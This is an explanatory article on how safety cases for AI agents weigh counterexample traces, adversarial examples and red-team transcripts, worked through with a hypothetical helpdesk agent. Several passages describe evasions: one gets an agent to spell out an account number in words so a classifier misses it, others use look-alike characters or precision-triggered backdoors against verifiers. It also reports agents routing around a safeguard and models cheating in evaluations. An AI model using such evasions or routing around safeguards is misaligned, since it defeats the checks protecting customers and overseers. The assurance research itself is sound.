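# Failure traces, adversarial examples and red-team transcripts as evidence in AI safety cases

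## What failure records are and what a safety case asks of them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The method comes from British safety engineering, where the operator of a nuclear plant or an oil platform writes the case and a regulator reviews it. Since about 2024, AI companies and government institutes have been adapting it to AI systems, including agents, which are AI models that act through software tools, for example by reading mail or querying a database. Some of the evidence comes from deliberate attempts to make the system fail. Each attempt ends with either a record of a failure or no failure found, and engineers and AI researchers disagree about how much each outcome contributes to the argument.

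### Where safety cases come from

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives are the conditions that must hold for the system to be safe enough. The arguments explain why those conditions hold, and the evidence supports the arguments. The scope sets out when all this is valid, such as who can use the system and which safeguards are running. Reviewers presume the system unsafe until the case convinces them otherwise. A developer who hands over a thousand pages of test logs has therefore not produced a safety case until someone explains why the logs bear on the objectives.

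Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Accidents did much to change safety regulation in other industries. Barrell (1992), then head of offshore safety at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, wrote that the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant had profoundly influenced how major hazards were controlled on land. In July 1988 the Piper Alpha disaster in the North Sea killed 167 people. The Cullen Inquiry that followed made 106 recommendations. The first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (quoted in Thompson and Taylor, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, 2018). Regulations followed in 1992, and HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) examined their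 early effects.

Before safety cases, assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport mostly meant following design rules for particular products. According to Buhl and colleagues, accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s led people to doubt that such rules made developers consider the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, developers choose their own methods but must justify the result. This suits AI, where the technology changes too fast for fixed rules to keep up.

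AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had a further reason to take up safety cases in 2024. Models at that time lacked the capabilities to cause certain severe harms, so a developer could use test results to argue that a model was unable to cause them. More capable models would need other arguments. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already mentioned safety cases, or something close to them, in their plans for such models. These plans are part of their safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies on testing and mitigation. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with such a framework. A safety case can show whether a particular system meets its developer's framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further in September 2026, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety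 documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

Current practice falls well short of these ambitions. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues acknowledged in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (2025) that nobody could yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra criticised companies for still not making structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. Feakins and colleagues also object that AI developers tend to argue for safety only after development.

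### One claim in GSN and in CAE

Suppose a company runs a helpdesk agent that reads incoming emails, fetches customer records and sends replies. The company's one requirement is that no customer data leaves the company until a person has approved the message.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, presents an argument for such a requirement as a diagram. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines the elements. A goal is a rectangle containing a claim, worded as a sentence that can be true or false. A strategy is a parallelogram describing how smaller goals support a larger one. A solution is a circle that refers to an item of evidence, and its text is a noun phrase because it makes no claim of its own. Context elements fix the scope of a claim, and an assumption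 is an oval marked "A" containing a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. Lines with solid arrowheads run from a claim to whatever supports it, and lines with hollow arrowheads run to context and assumptions.

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) covers the same ground with fewer parts. In Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, the firm that developed the notation defines a claim as a statement that a reader can assess as true or false, an argument as a description of the approach that supports it, and evidence as a reference to the supporting material. The helpdesk requirement looks like this in both:

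| GSN element | Wording in the helpdesk case | Nearest CAE element |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The agent sends no customer data outside the company before a person has approved the message. | Claim |
| Strategy | Argument over each route by which data can leave | Argument |
| Supporting goal 1 | The mail tool holds every message with customer data until a person approves it. | Sub-claim |
| Supporting goal 2 | The agent has no outgoing route except the mail tool. | Sub-claim |
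| Solution for goal 1 | Red-team report on the mail tool | Evidence |
| Solution for goal 2 | Audit of network permissions | Evidence |
| Context | Agent release 4, with database access and one mail tool | Explanatory text attached to the claim |
| Assumption | Only human staff can operate the approval button. | Claim marked as an assumption |

The diagram represents the claim that the top goal is true if both supporting goals are true. The SCSC standard warns that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument, but the diagram does give readers specific claims to challenge. For example, if data could also leave through log files that an outside supplier reads, supporting goal 2 is false. The current version of the standard includes notation for recording such challenges.

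Adelard treats the argument element as optional where the link between evidence and claim is obvious. Feakins and colleagues are stricter, and criticise a published AI framework for relying on evidence alone to support the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. The stricter practice seems right for evidence from testing. A report that a red team spent two weeks on the mail tool and found no leak supports the first sub-claim only if the team would probably have found any leak that existed, and that condition needs an argument.

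### Three kinds of failure record

A failure record is any stored instance of a system breaking a stated requirement. If the helpdesk agent emails an order number to a supplier without approval, for example, nobody can call that a failure until the company has decided whether order numbers are customer data.

Verification tools produce the first kind of record, the counterexample trace. An engineer writes an abstract model, meaning a simplified formal description of the system, and states a property that should always hold. In model checking, the tool then searches every reachable state of the abstract model for a violation. Rushby, in *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*, gives an idea of how much such a description can omit. His example, loosely based on the fuel control computers of an Airbus, is a controller that in each cycle either computes the correct output from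 its sensor data or, after a hardware fault, emits any value except the correct one. What the sensors measure and how the control laws work do not appear at all. If the property holds in every reachable state, the tool can often prove it, and if it does not, the tool can often return a counterexample. Rushby writes a successful proof in the form

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ C

which reads: under the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, the design S satisfies the claim C. The proof will not go through until the engineer has written down every assumption that it needs, and a safety case can then examine each of them.

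A trace for the helpdesk agent might have four steps. The agent drafts a harmless reply; a member of staff approves it; a second email arrives, and the agent adds the customer's payment history to the approved draft; the mail tool sends the draft because its status is still "approved". The record contains this ordered list of states and the property that the last state violates. Anyone with the abstract model and the property can step through the trace by hand and reach the same violation every time. The trace does not show whether the deployed agent would ever take those steps. The tool can find this fault only if the engineer included edits after approval in the abstract model.

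An adversarial example is an input, usually a slightly altered version of an ordinary one, chosen to make a neural network give a wrong output. Researchers find some by hand, but more often a program tries many small changes and keeps those that push the network towards an error. Suppose the mail tool relies on a small neural network to decide which drafts contain customer data and so need approval. The network flags a draft containing an account number, but lets it through when look-alike characters replace some of the digits. The record should hold the original input, the altered one, the output for each, and the exact version of the network. If the network and the text processing stay the same, the error normally recurs because this sort of classifier involves little randomness, but retraining the network may remove the error.

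A red-team transcript records an exchange in which testers, who may be people or programs, tried to make an AI system do something forbidden. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe both a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for working attacks and has had hundreds of participants, and an automated red-teaming system. Anthropic wanted the automated system to match or exceed what all the participants could find together. It compared the system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026, and declared the goal complete in October.

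In a helpdesk transcript, a tester might pose as a customer's accountant, explain that the office mail filter blocks digits, and ask the agent to write out the account number in words. The agent does so, the classifier detects no number, and the message goes out without approval. A full transcript contains every message in both directions, each tool call, and the tester's judgment of which requirement the agent broke. It is harder to reproduce than the other two kinds of record because it requires the same model version, standing instructions, tools, data and randomness settings. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so an attack that worked once may fail on the next nineteen tries. A useful record therefore gives the number of attempts as well as the number of successes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*,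 also point out that many applications depend on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. The version that failed may no longer be available to test.

### What a failure shows and what a clean result shows

A clean result is a search or test that finds no failure. Anyone writing a safety case has to explain what a failure shows and what a clean result shows. The two are not symmetrical as evidence, and what each shows depends on the wording of the claim.

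The helpdesk goal is that something never happens, so one genuine transcript in which release 4 sends a customer record without approval refutes it, however many other runs are clean. If the goal were instead that the agent leaks data less than once in a thousand runs, a single leak in a thousand test runs would not refute it. An agent that leaks once in two thousand runs meets that goal, yet has about a 39% chance of leaking at least once in such a test. A leak within the first ten runs would be strong evidence against the claim, since an agent right at the limit of one in a thousand would leak that early only about 1% of the time, but the claim could still be true.

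These figures are valid only if the test runs resemble the runs the claim is about. Red-teamers choose inputs they expect to cause trouble, so a transcript shows that a leak is possible but very little about how often ordinary customers would cause one. A counterexample trace gives no information about frequency unless the abstract model includes probabilities. Frequency in ordinary use may also be the wrong quantity to measure. An attacker who finds an email that works can send it repeatedly, so a rate claim that is true of customers may be badly wrong for attackers.

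The top-level claims in an AI safety case are often about rates. In the illustrative sketch by Buhl and colleagues, risk is unacceptable if the system has a yearly probability of 10⁻⁷ or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The evidence they list includes a report from external red-teamers. No red team could measure a rate that low directly, so intermediate claims have to connect the report to the top-level claim.

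The likelihood ratio is one way to express what a result contributes. It is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is safe. A ratio above 1 favours "unsafe" and a ratio below 1 favours "safe". In the rate version of the helpdesk claim, suppose an agent counts as safe if it leaks less than once in a thousand runs. Suppose also that a two-week red-team exercise would find a leak in 80% of unsafe agents and in 5% of safe ones, which may still leak rarely. If the team finds a leak, the ratio is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. If it finds none, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives the new odds, so a reviewer who started at even odds would put the probability that the agent is unsafe at about 94% after a leak and about 17% after a clean result.

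A clean result from a weaker team has nearly no value as evidence. If the team would find a leak in only 10% of unsafe agents, and in 5% of safe ones, the ratio for a clean result is 0.90 / 0.95, and the reviewer's probability that the agent is unsafe moves from 50% to about 49%. This is why AISI says that such negative evidence needs positive arguments for the reliability of the search, for instance that the red team was capable and had good incentives. The "never" claim is the limiting case, because a safe agent then cannot leak. The denominator of the ratio for a leak is therefore zero, and a genuine leak proves the agent unsafe whatever the reviewer believed before.

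A search that finds no failures does not show how likely it was to find one. There are four views on what could justify an estimate of that likelihood, or on whether a safety case should rest on such an estimate. The strictest is that only an exhaustive search shows the absence of failure. The second is statistical: the value of a clean test depends on its power, meaning its chance of catching failures that occur at a given rate. The third is that a failed attack should be judged by the strength of the attacker, including skill, budget and access to the system. The fourth is that clean results deserve less weight, and that a case grows stronger as its authors find failures, resolve them and record why each no longer threatens the claim.

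## The view that only an exhaustive search shows absence of failure

The strictest view of tests that find no failures is older than AI safety. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing a program can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers, in a computer his university had installed. Testing all 2⁵⁴ pairs of integers, at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of these multiplications in its working life, but users needed every one to be correct because nobody knew in advance which ones they would request. A sample of test cases could miss an entire class of critical inputs. Dijkstra concluded that engineers can demonstrate correctness only by looking inside the mechanism and reasoning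 from its structure.

The argument is stronger for a system with attackers, because someone who wants the helpdesk agent's customer records will keep trying emails until one works, whereas people who use a multiplier do not look for numbers it gets wrong. Dijkstra also worried about program size, because if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability roughly pᴺ. With a thousand components, each 99.9% likely to be correct, that probability is only about 37%.

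The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception to his remark. If a function has a finite set of inputs, trying every one of them proves it correct. Model checking uses this exception by having the engineer simplify the system until a computer can visit all of its states.

Versions of the strict view have prominent supporters in AI safety. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro state it in the title of their 2023 paper, *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities). In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed "guaranteed safe AI". Developers would write a mathematical description of the world in which the AI acts and a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable.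 A verifier would then produce an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification. The proposal also allows a proven limit on the probability of harm where certainty is out of reach. Rushby takes a milder position. He wants tools to check the parts of a safety argument that classical logic can express, so that experts can save their judgment for the rest.

### Model checking the helpdesk agent

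To check the helpdesk agent, an engineer first describes it as a set of states and a set of transitions, which are the steps that lead from one state to another. Suppose the description covers a single email. A state consists of the stage that the agent has reached and a flag that records whether a person has approved the reply. With seven stages and two values of the flag there are 14 combinations. The agent starts at "idle" with the flag at "no", and it can take these steps:

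| Stage before | Action | Stage after | Approval flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Read mail | Mail read | Unchanged |
| Mail read | Fetch record | Record fetched | Unchanged |
| Record fetched | Request approval | Waiting | Unchanged |
| Waiting | Approve | Ready | Becomes "yes" |
| Waiting | Time out | Timed out | Unchanged |
| Timed out | Retry | Ready | Unchanged |
| Ready | Send | Sent | Unchanged |

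The engineer then writes the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for claims about the order of events. "No send until approve" becomes

¬send W approve

where ¬ means "not" and W means "weak until". No send may happen before an approval, and if nobody ever approves, no send may ever happen. The ordinary "until" of temporal logic would also require the approval to arrive eventually. An agent whose staff ignored a request would then violate the property, although it had leaked nothing. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of agents built on large language models (LLMs). They define a safety property in the same way, as a temporal-logic formula over the agent's sequence of actions. One of their examples is the rule that authentication must come before data access.

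Since the flag records any approval, the formula reduces to a condition on single states, namely that the agent is never at "sent" while the flag is at "no". A condition that holds in every reachable state is called an invariant.

The tool lists every state the agent can reach in one step, then in two, and so on, and records the states it has visited. Each of the first three steps leads to only one new state. At the fourth step the search branches, because the approval request can succeed or time out. At the fifth it reaches "sent" with approval, which is allowed, and "ready" without approval. At the sixth it reaches "sent" without approval and stops. The counterexample trace reads: mail read, record fetched, approval requested, approval times out, retry, message sent.

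The fault lies in the retry routine, which resumes the job at delivery instead of asking again. Testers could easily miss it. If staff fail to answer in time in one case in a thousand, a test with 100 emails has only about a 10% chance of including a timeout. The model checker checks the timeout case however rare it is, because the abstract model contains no probabilities.

Suppose the engineer repairs the routine so that a retry sends a new request and returns the agent to "waiting". The tool runs again and finds seven reachable states, none of which violates the property. Each retry leads back to a state the tool has already visited, so the search ends. The agent could time out and retry any number of times, so the abstract model has infinitely many possible runs. The search covers all of them by checking seven states, which no amount of testing could do.

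### What the pass proves

The pass proves that no send comes before an approval in any run of the repaired abstract model, but not that the agent sends the text the person approved. Drafts in the model have no content, so the earlier fault, in which the agent changed a draft after approval, cannot occur in it. The proof also assumes that there is no second email, no route out of the company other than the mail tool, and no program that can press the approval button. Each of these assumptions needs its own support in the safety case.

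Adding the missing detail makes the search much larger. Two emails handled at the same time give 14 × 14 = 196 combinations, and ten give about 289 billion. Engineers call this the state explosion problem and often respond by setting a bound, such as a maximum number of emails or steps. A bounded search can still find faults, but a clean result holds only up to the bound. If the engineer had limited the search of the original helpdesk agent to five steps, the tool would have reported no violation, because the first one comes at step six.

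Rushby recommends k-induction, a method that can remove the bound on the number of steps. The tool checks that the first k states of every run are good, and that any k good states in a row can lead only to another good state. For the repaired agent, k = 1 is not enough. "Ready" without approval counts as a good state, since the agent has sent nothing yet, but one more step would violate the property, and the tool cannot rule this out by looking at one state at a time. With k = 2 the proof succeeds, because no transition in the repaired version leads to "ready" without setting the flag to "yes". Such tools pass the checks to solvers, programs that decide whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical constraints. According to Rushby, good solvers routinely handle thousands of variables in a few seconds.

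### False alarms, empty passes and probability claims

Simplification can also produce spurious counterexamples, which are traces of failures that cannot happen in the real system. Suppose the engineer extends the abstract model to two emails but keeps a single approval flag for both. The checking tool returns a trace in which a staff member approves reply A and the agent sends reply B. In the real mail tool, each approval carries the number of one message, so approving reply A does not allow the agent to send reply B.

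In 2000 Edmund Clarke and colleagues published an automatic remedy, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. The tool replays each trace on a more detailed description of the system. If the trace runs to the end, the fault is real at that level of detail. If it gets stuck, the tool identifies the step that failed, adds the missing detail (here, a separate flag for each message) and searches again. The process ends when a trace runs to the end or the property holds, although on a large system it may run out of time or memory first.

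A cautious simplification, such as an abstract model with one flag for two emails, allows more behaviour than the real system has. It can therefore raise false alarms, but if it passes, the real system satisfies the property too. If an abstract model instead leaves behaviour out, its counterexamples are real, but a pass may be worthless, for instance if the model omits log files that the deployed agent writes and a supplier can read. A safety case that relies on a pass therefore needs an argument that the abstract model includes everything relevant that the agent can do, while one that relies on a counterexample needs only a successful replay.

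Even when the tool works perfectly, a property can pass only because the situation it covers never arises in the model. Specialists call this a vacuous pass. For example, "no send until approve" would hold trivially if a careless repair made it impossible for the agent to send anything, and "after every timeout the agent asks again" would hold trivially if the engineer forgot to include timeouts. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported in the 1990s that about 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that such passes always pointed to a real problem. The engineer can guard against them by running the tool on a claim that should be false, such as "the agent never sends a message". The tool should return a counterexample in which a person approves a reply and the agent sends it. That trace belongs in the safety case next to the pass, because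 it shows that the property had something to rule out.

Claims about probability need a different kind of counterexample. Suppose the claim is that the agent sends an unapproved message in at most 1% of runs, and the engineer has added a probability to each transition. The tool finds three ways for it to happen:

| Trace ending in an unapproved send | Probability |
|---|---|
| Approval times out and the retry skips the request | 0.006 |
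| The mail tool restarts and loses the flag | 0.003 |
| Two requests collide and one approval counts for both | 0.002 |

All three traces are needed to refute the claim, because their combined probability is 0.011, which exceeds 0.01, while the most likely pair reaches only 0.009. The probabilities can be added because a run can follow only one of the three traces. The counterexample is therefore the whole set, and a safety case that stored only the most likely trace would not contain a refutation. The result also depends on the probabilities that the engineer supplied, so it is uncertain if the figure for timeouts is a guess.

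### Proofs about neural networks

The classifier that decides which drafts contain customer data is a neural network. Its inputs are lists of real numbers, so no tool can visit them one by one. Researchers usually verify a narrower property, local robustness. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, define it for a network that gives each class i a score fᵢ(x) and picks the class with the highest score. For an input x₀ with correct class y and a radius ε, the network is locally robust if

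f_y(x) − fᵢ(x) > 0 for every other class i and every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε.

The condition on x means that no number in the input differs from its original value by more than ε. With ε = 1/255, for example, each colour value in an image can change by at most one step. The property covers only inputs near x₀, so a proof for one draft or image gives no assurance about another.

A typical verifier first runs an attack, in case a wrong answer is easy to find. It then computes a lower bound on the score difference over the whole region. If the bound is above zero, the property holds. Otherwise the verifier splits the problem and tries each part separately. For example, a toy network might have one input x between −1 and 1 and a score difference of 0.5 + max(0, x) − x. The term max(0, x) is a ReLU, the most common kind of artificial neuron, which outputs zero for negative inputs. Bounding each term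 separately gives 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5, which is below zero, so the verifier splits the problem at x = 0. For x ≥ 0, the neuron outputs x, the two terms cancel, and the difference is exactly 0.5. For x < 0, the neuron outputs zero and the difference is more than 0.5. The property therefore holds for all of the infinitely many inputs, after checking only two cases. A real network may have many thousands of neurons, and the number of cases can double with each neuron that the verifier has to split.

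A verifier can return a proof, an adversarial example, or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if the property is true whenever the verifier returns "true", and complete if the verifier returns "true" whenever the property is true. With unlimited time, a complete verifier would never need to return "unknown", but in practice every run has a time limit.

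An adversarial example is easy to check, because anyone can feed it to the network and look at the output. A proof covers infinitely many inputs, so running the network cannot confirm it. Anyone who relies on the proof has to trust the verifier or obtain a certificate, a record of the reasoning that a simpler program can check. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) organise the yearly verification competition and report on it in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. When tools disagree, the burden of proof falls on the tool that reports a violation, and the organisers run the network on its counterexample. They regard compulsory certificates as a longer-term goal.

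The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,373 problems in its regular track. The four highest-placed tools did as follows:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved about 94% of the problems. Second place went to Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University had built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for the largest network, which had 138 million parameters. But difficulty does not depend on size alone. In a separate run on six image classifiers trained specifically to be provably robust, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each.

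One of the competition's benchmarks resembles the helpdesk classifier. It uses very small networks that sort sentences into two classes, for example to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The benchmark's designers rewrote each sentence in many ways that preserved its meaning, turned each version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. A network passes if it gives every point in the box the right class. The two best tools settled all 1,080 problems and found counterexamples in 662 of them. Each counterexample is a point in the box and may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. Like an unreplayed trace from an abstract model, it cannot count as a failure of the mail filter until the record includes an actual sentence.

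### Errors in the verifiers

Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Some of the causes were trivial. A tool called Agate accounted for 955 of these cases, and its developer traced its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out. False proofs are more serious for a safety case and harder to detect, because a tool's false claim that a network is safe goes unnoticed unless someone finds a counterexample.

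In 2023, a tool called Marabou reported proofs for an entire benchmark of vision transformers, which are image classifiers with an architecture related to that of language models. According to Zhou and colleagues, these results later turned out to be unsound. The same problem could not be ruled out in the 2026 competition. On its benchmark of vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's designers had filtered out most of the problems with known adversarial examples, and warn that this version may not reveal unsound verifiers.

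Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks to misclassify particular inputs chosen in advance and to resist attack everywhere else. They kept only the 206 planted counterexamples that strong attacks, including one with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps per start, failed to find. Most lay extremely close to the boundary between two classes. Because these counterexamples were known to exist, any verifier that claimed to prove there were none had to be wrong.

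Three well-known verifiers have made false claims. The 2023 version of Marabou made 29, on vision transformers and on a network with another type of neuron. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each made ten in one of their settings, all on networks with average-pooling layers, which shrink an image by averaging neighbouring values. Both tools computed their bounds with the same software library, whose calculations were valid only if the averaging windows did not overlap or leave gaps. The library's developers fixed the error after receiving the test cases.

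None of these errors occurred on the plain convolutional or fully connected networks, so an overall error rate would be misleading in a safety case. It would be more useful to show that the tool has passed tests on networks with the same types of layer as the network the case covers. Agreement between tools is also weaker evidence than it looks, because α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would have confirmed each other's mistake.

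*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a soundness benchmark in which every problem had a counterexample, so any claim of safety probably meant a bug. The 2026 version had 60 problems. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and received one penalty, while NeuralSAT found 13 and received eight. The best tool can evidently now find many of the hidden counterexamples.

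A correct proof may still be about a slightly different network from the one in use. Proofs generally treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers round. In single precision, a common number format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while in double precision it gives 1. The result also depends on the order of operations, which can change from run to run on parallel hardware. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that exploit such errors and disprove a complete verifier's claims of robustness. Szász and colleagues built networks with a backdoor that reacts to the precision or order of the additions. In theory such a network behaves well, but on the chosen hardware it can swap its classes for most inputs. The attack worked against every verifier they tested. Doing the proof in exact arithmetic would not help,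 since the deployed network would still round.

Rounding also makes it harder to tell a failure from a near miss. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples whose inputs fell outside the stated limits by a small tolerance, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. Since 2026 the input has to respect the limits exactly. If the output meets the conditions for a violation only to within 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but its counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. A safety case needs a similar rule, and its authors should set it before they see the results.

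### Language models and the software around them

One objection is that these verification results don't extend to the systems that people worry about. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, while large language models have many billions. The vision transformers that were so hard to verify have fewer than 80,000. Safety requirements are also hard to specify formally. "Do not reveal customer data" is not a statement about small changes to one input, and nobody has a formula that separates all harmful texts from harmless ones.

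Supporters of formal methods can reply that the software around the language model can be checked exhaustively. The approval flag, the mail tool and the network permissions are ordinary code with a limited number of relevant states. The engineer need only assume that the language model may attempt any action at any time, much as Rushby's faulty controller may emit any wrong value. Suppose the mail tool refuses every message whose flag is at "no", and the language model cannot set the flag. The agent can then reach "sent" only after a person has approved. This holds even if an attacker controls every word of the language model's output, which is a broader claim than any red-team exercise could support.

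The reply is convincing for requirements about which actions may happen and in what order. It fails for requirements about content, because no variable in the mail tool records whether an email is misleading or whether the person who approved it read it properly. The reply also assumes that the agent has no other way to take the unsafe action. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions through software tools, in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. The reviewers say that this single study needs replication. Its result is a reason to take the second supporting goal in the helpdesk case, that the agent has no outgoing route except the mail tool, as seriously as the first.

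Someone also has to write the property, and a language model can get the meaning wrong when it translates a company's rules into formal notation. In one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations into a standard planning language had the right meaning. Many more were valid notation, so a tool would have accepted them. If a translation turned "until a person approves" into "until the agent requests approval", the original helpdesk agent would pass despite its faulty retry routine.

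## The view that a clean test counts by its statistical power

A company that cannot prove anything about the language model inside its helpdesk agent can still run the agent a few thousand times and count the leaks. On the statistical view, a test with no leaks is evidence that the leak rate is below some bound, and more clean runs reduce that bound. Dijkstra's remark still holds, because no number of clean runs brings the bound to zero. Supporters of this view accept that, since most engineering requirements tolerate some rate of failure.

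### The rule of three

Suppose the agent leaks with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest leak rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 300 clean runs the bound is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. An agent that leaks in 0.1% of its tasks would leak about 1,000 times in a million tasks.

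A company that always computes its bound this way will set it too low in at most 5% of tests. Saying there is a 95% probability that this particular agent's rate is below the bound is a different claim, and it requires a prior belief about the rate. The same reasoning works when a test finds failures. With one leak in 3,000 runs, the bound rises from 0.10% to about 0.16%.

The calculation assumes that somebody notices every leak. UK AISI used an automated monitor to find AI models cheating in its evaluations, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If the helpdesk company's monitor catches only 80% of leaks, 3,000 runs without a recorded leak put an upper bound of about 0.125% on the true rate.

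### Why testing cannot establish very low rates

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants ran into the limits of this method decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement that critical systems on civil airliners have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. They calculate that even this strict requirement leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

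They then ask what an observer who starts in near-complete ignorance should believe after watching a program run for t₀ hours without failure. The probability that it will survive another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half. An observer who wants even odds that a system will run for another billion hours without failure must therefore first watch it run for a billion hours without failure, which takes about 114,000 years. Running 1,000 copies side by side would shorten the test to about 114 years.

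The alternative is to start with a strong belief that the program is reliable. In one of their examples, the observer needs a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand, so the observer has to more or less believe in the million hours before testing starts. A good track record does not justify such a belief either. If a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, an observer with no other information should put the chance of success in the next project at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 90% after eight successes.

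Finding and removing faults during testing also brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system in which total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the remaining ones can be extremely rare. In some large systems about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. (Whether the count of clean runs must restart after each fix is a separate problem.)

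Standards do not fully reflect this. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level, though it also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Conservative Bayesian inference lets a reviewer use prior beliefs without inventing any the reviewer doesn't hold. As *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains, the reviewer states only a few beliefs, considers every prior distribution consistent with them, and reports the lowest confidence that any of these priors would give.

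Suppose a design review has left the helpdesk company's reviewer 50% sure that the leak rate is at most 1 in 10,000, with no view about the other half of the probability. The claim is that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The worst prior puts 50% exactly at 1 in 10,000 and the rest just above 1 in 1,000, where the claim is false but a clean test is as likely as it can be. After n clean runs, the reviewer's confidence in the claim is at least

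0.9999ⁿ / (0.9999ⁿ + 0.999ⁿ)

With 3,000 clean runs this comes to 94%. If the reviewer had been only 10% sure after the design review, the same test would raise the figure to 62%. If the reviewer had no confidence after the review, the worst prior would put all the probability on failure rates above 1 in 1,000. The result would then stay at zero however long the test ran, because testing here can only increase confidence that came from somewhere else.

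*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) extends the method to tests that include failures. If there is some prior probability that the software is free of faults, and no test fails, the worst-case confidence that it will run without failure in future approaches 100% as successful runs accumulate. After a single failure, that confidence levels off below 100%, because software that has failed cannot be free of faults.

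### How far a clean result should move a reviewer

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the likelihood ratio to tests of AI models. Kaur works at the research arm of a security vendor, but the formulas are elementary and anyone can check them with a calculator. Let pᵤ be the rate of harmful outputs if the system is unsafe and pₛ the rate if it is safe. After n independent clean trials, the likelihood ratio is

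Λ₀ = [(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)]ⁿ

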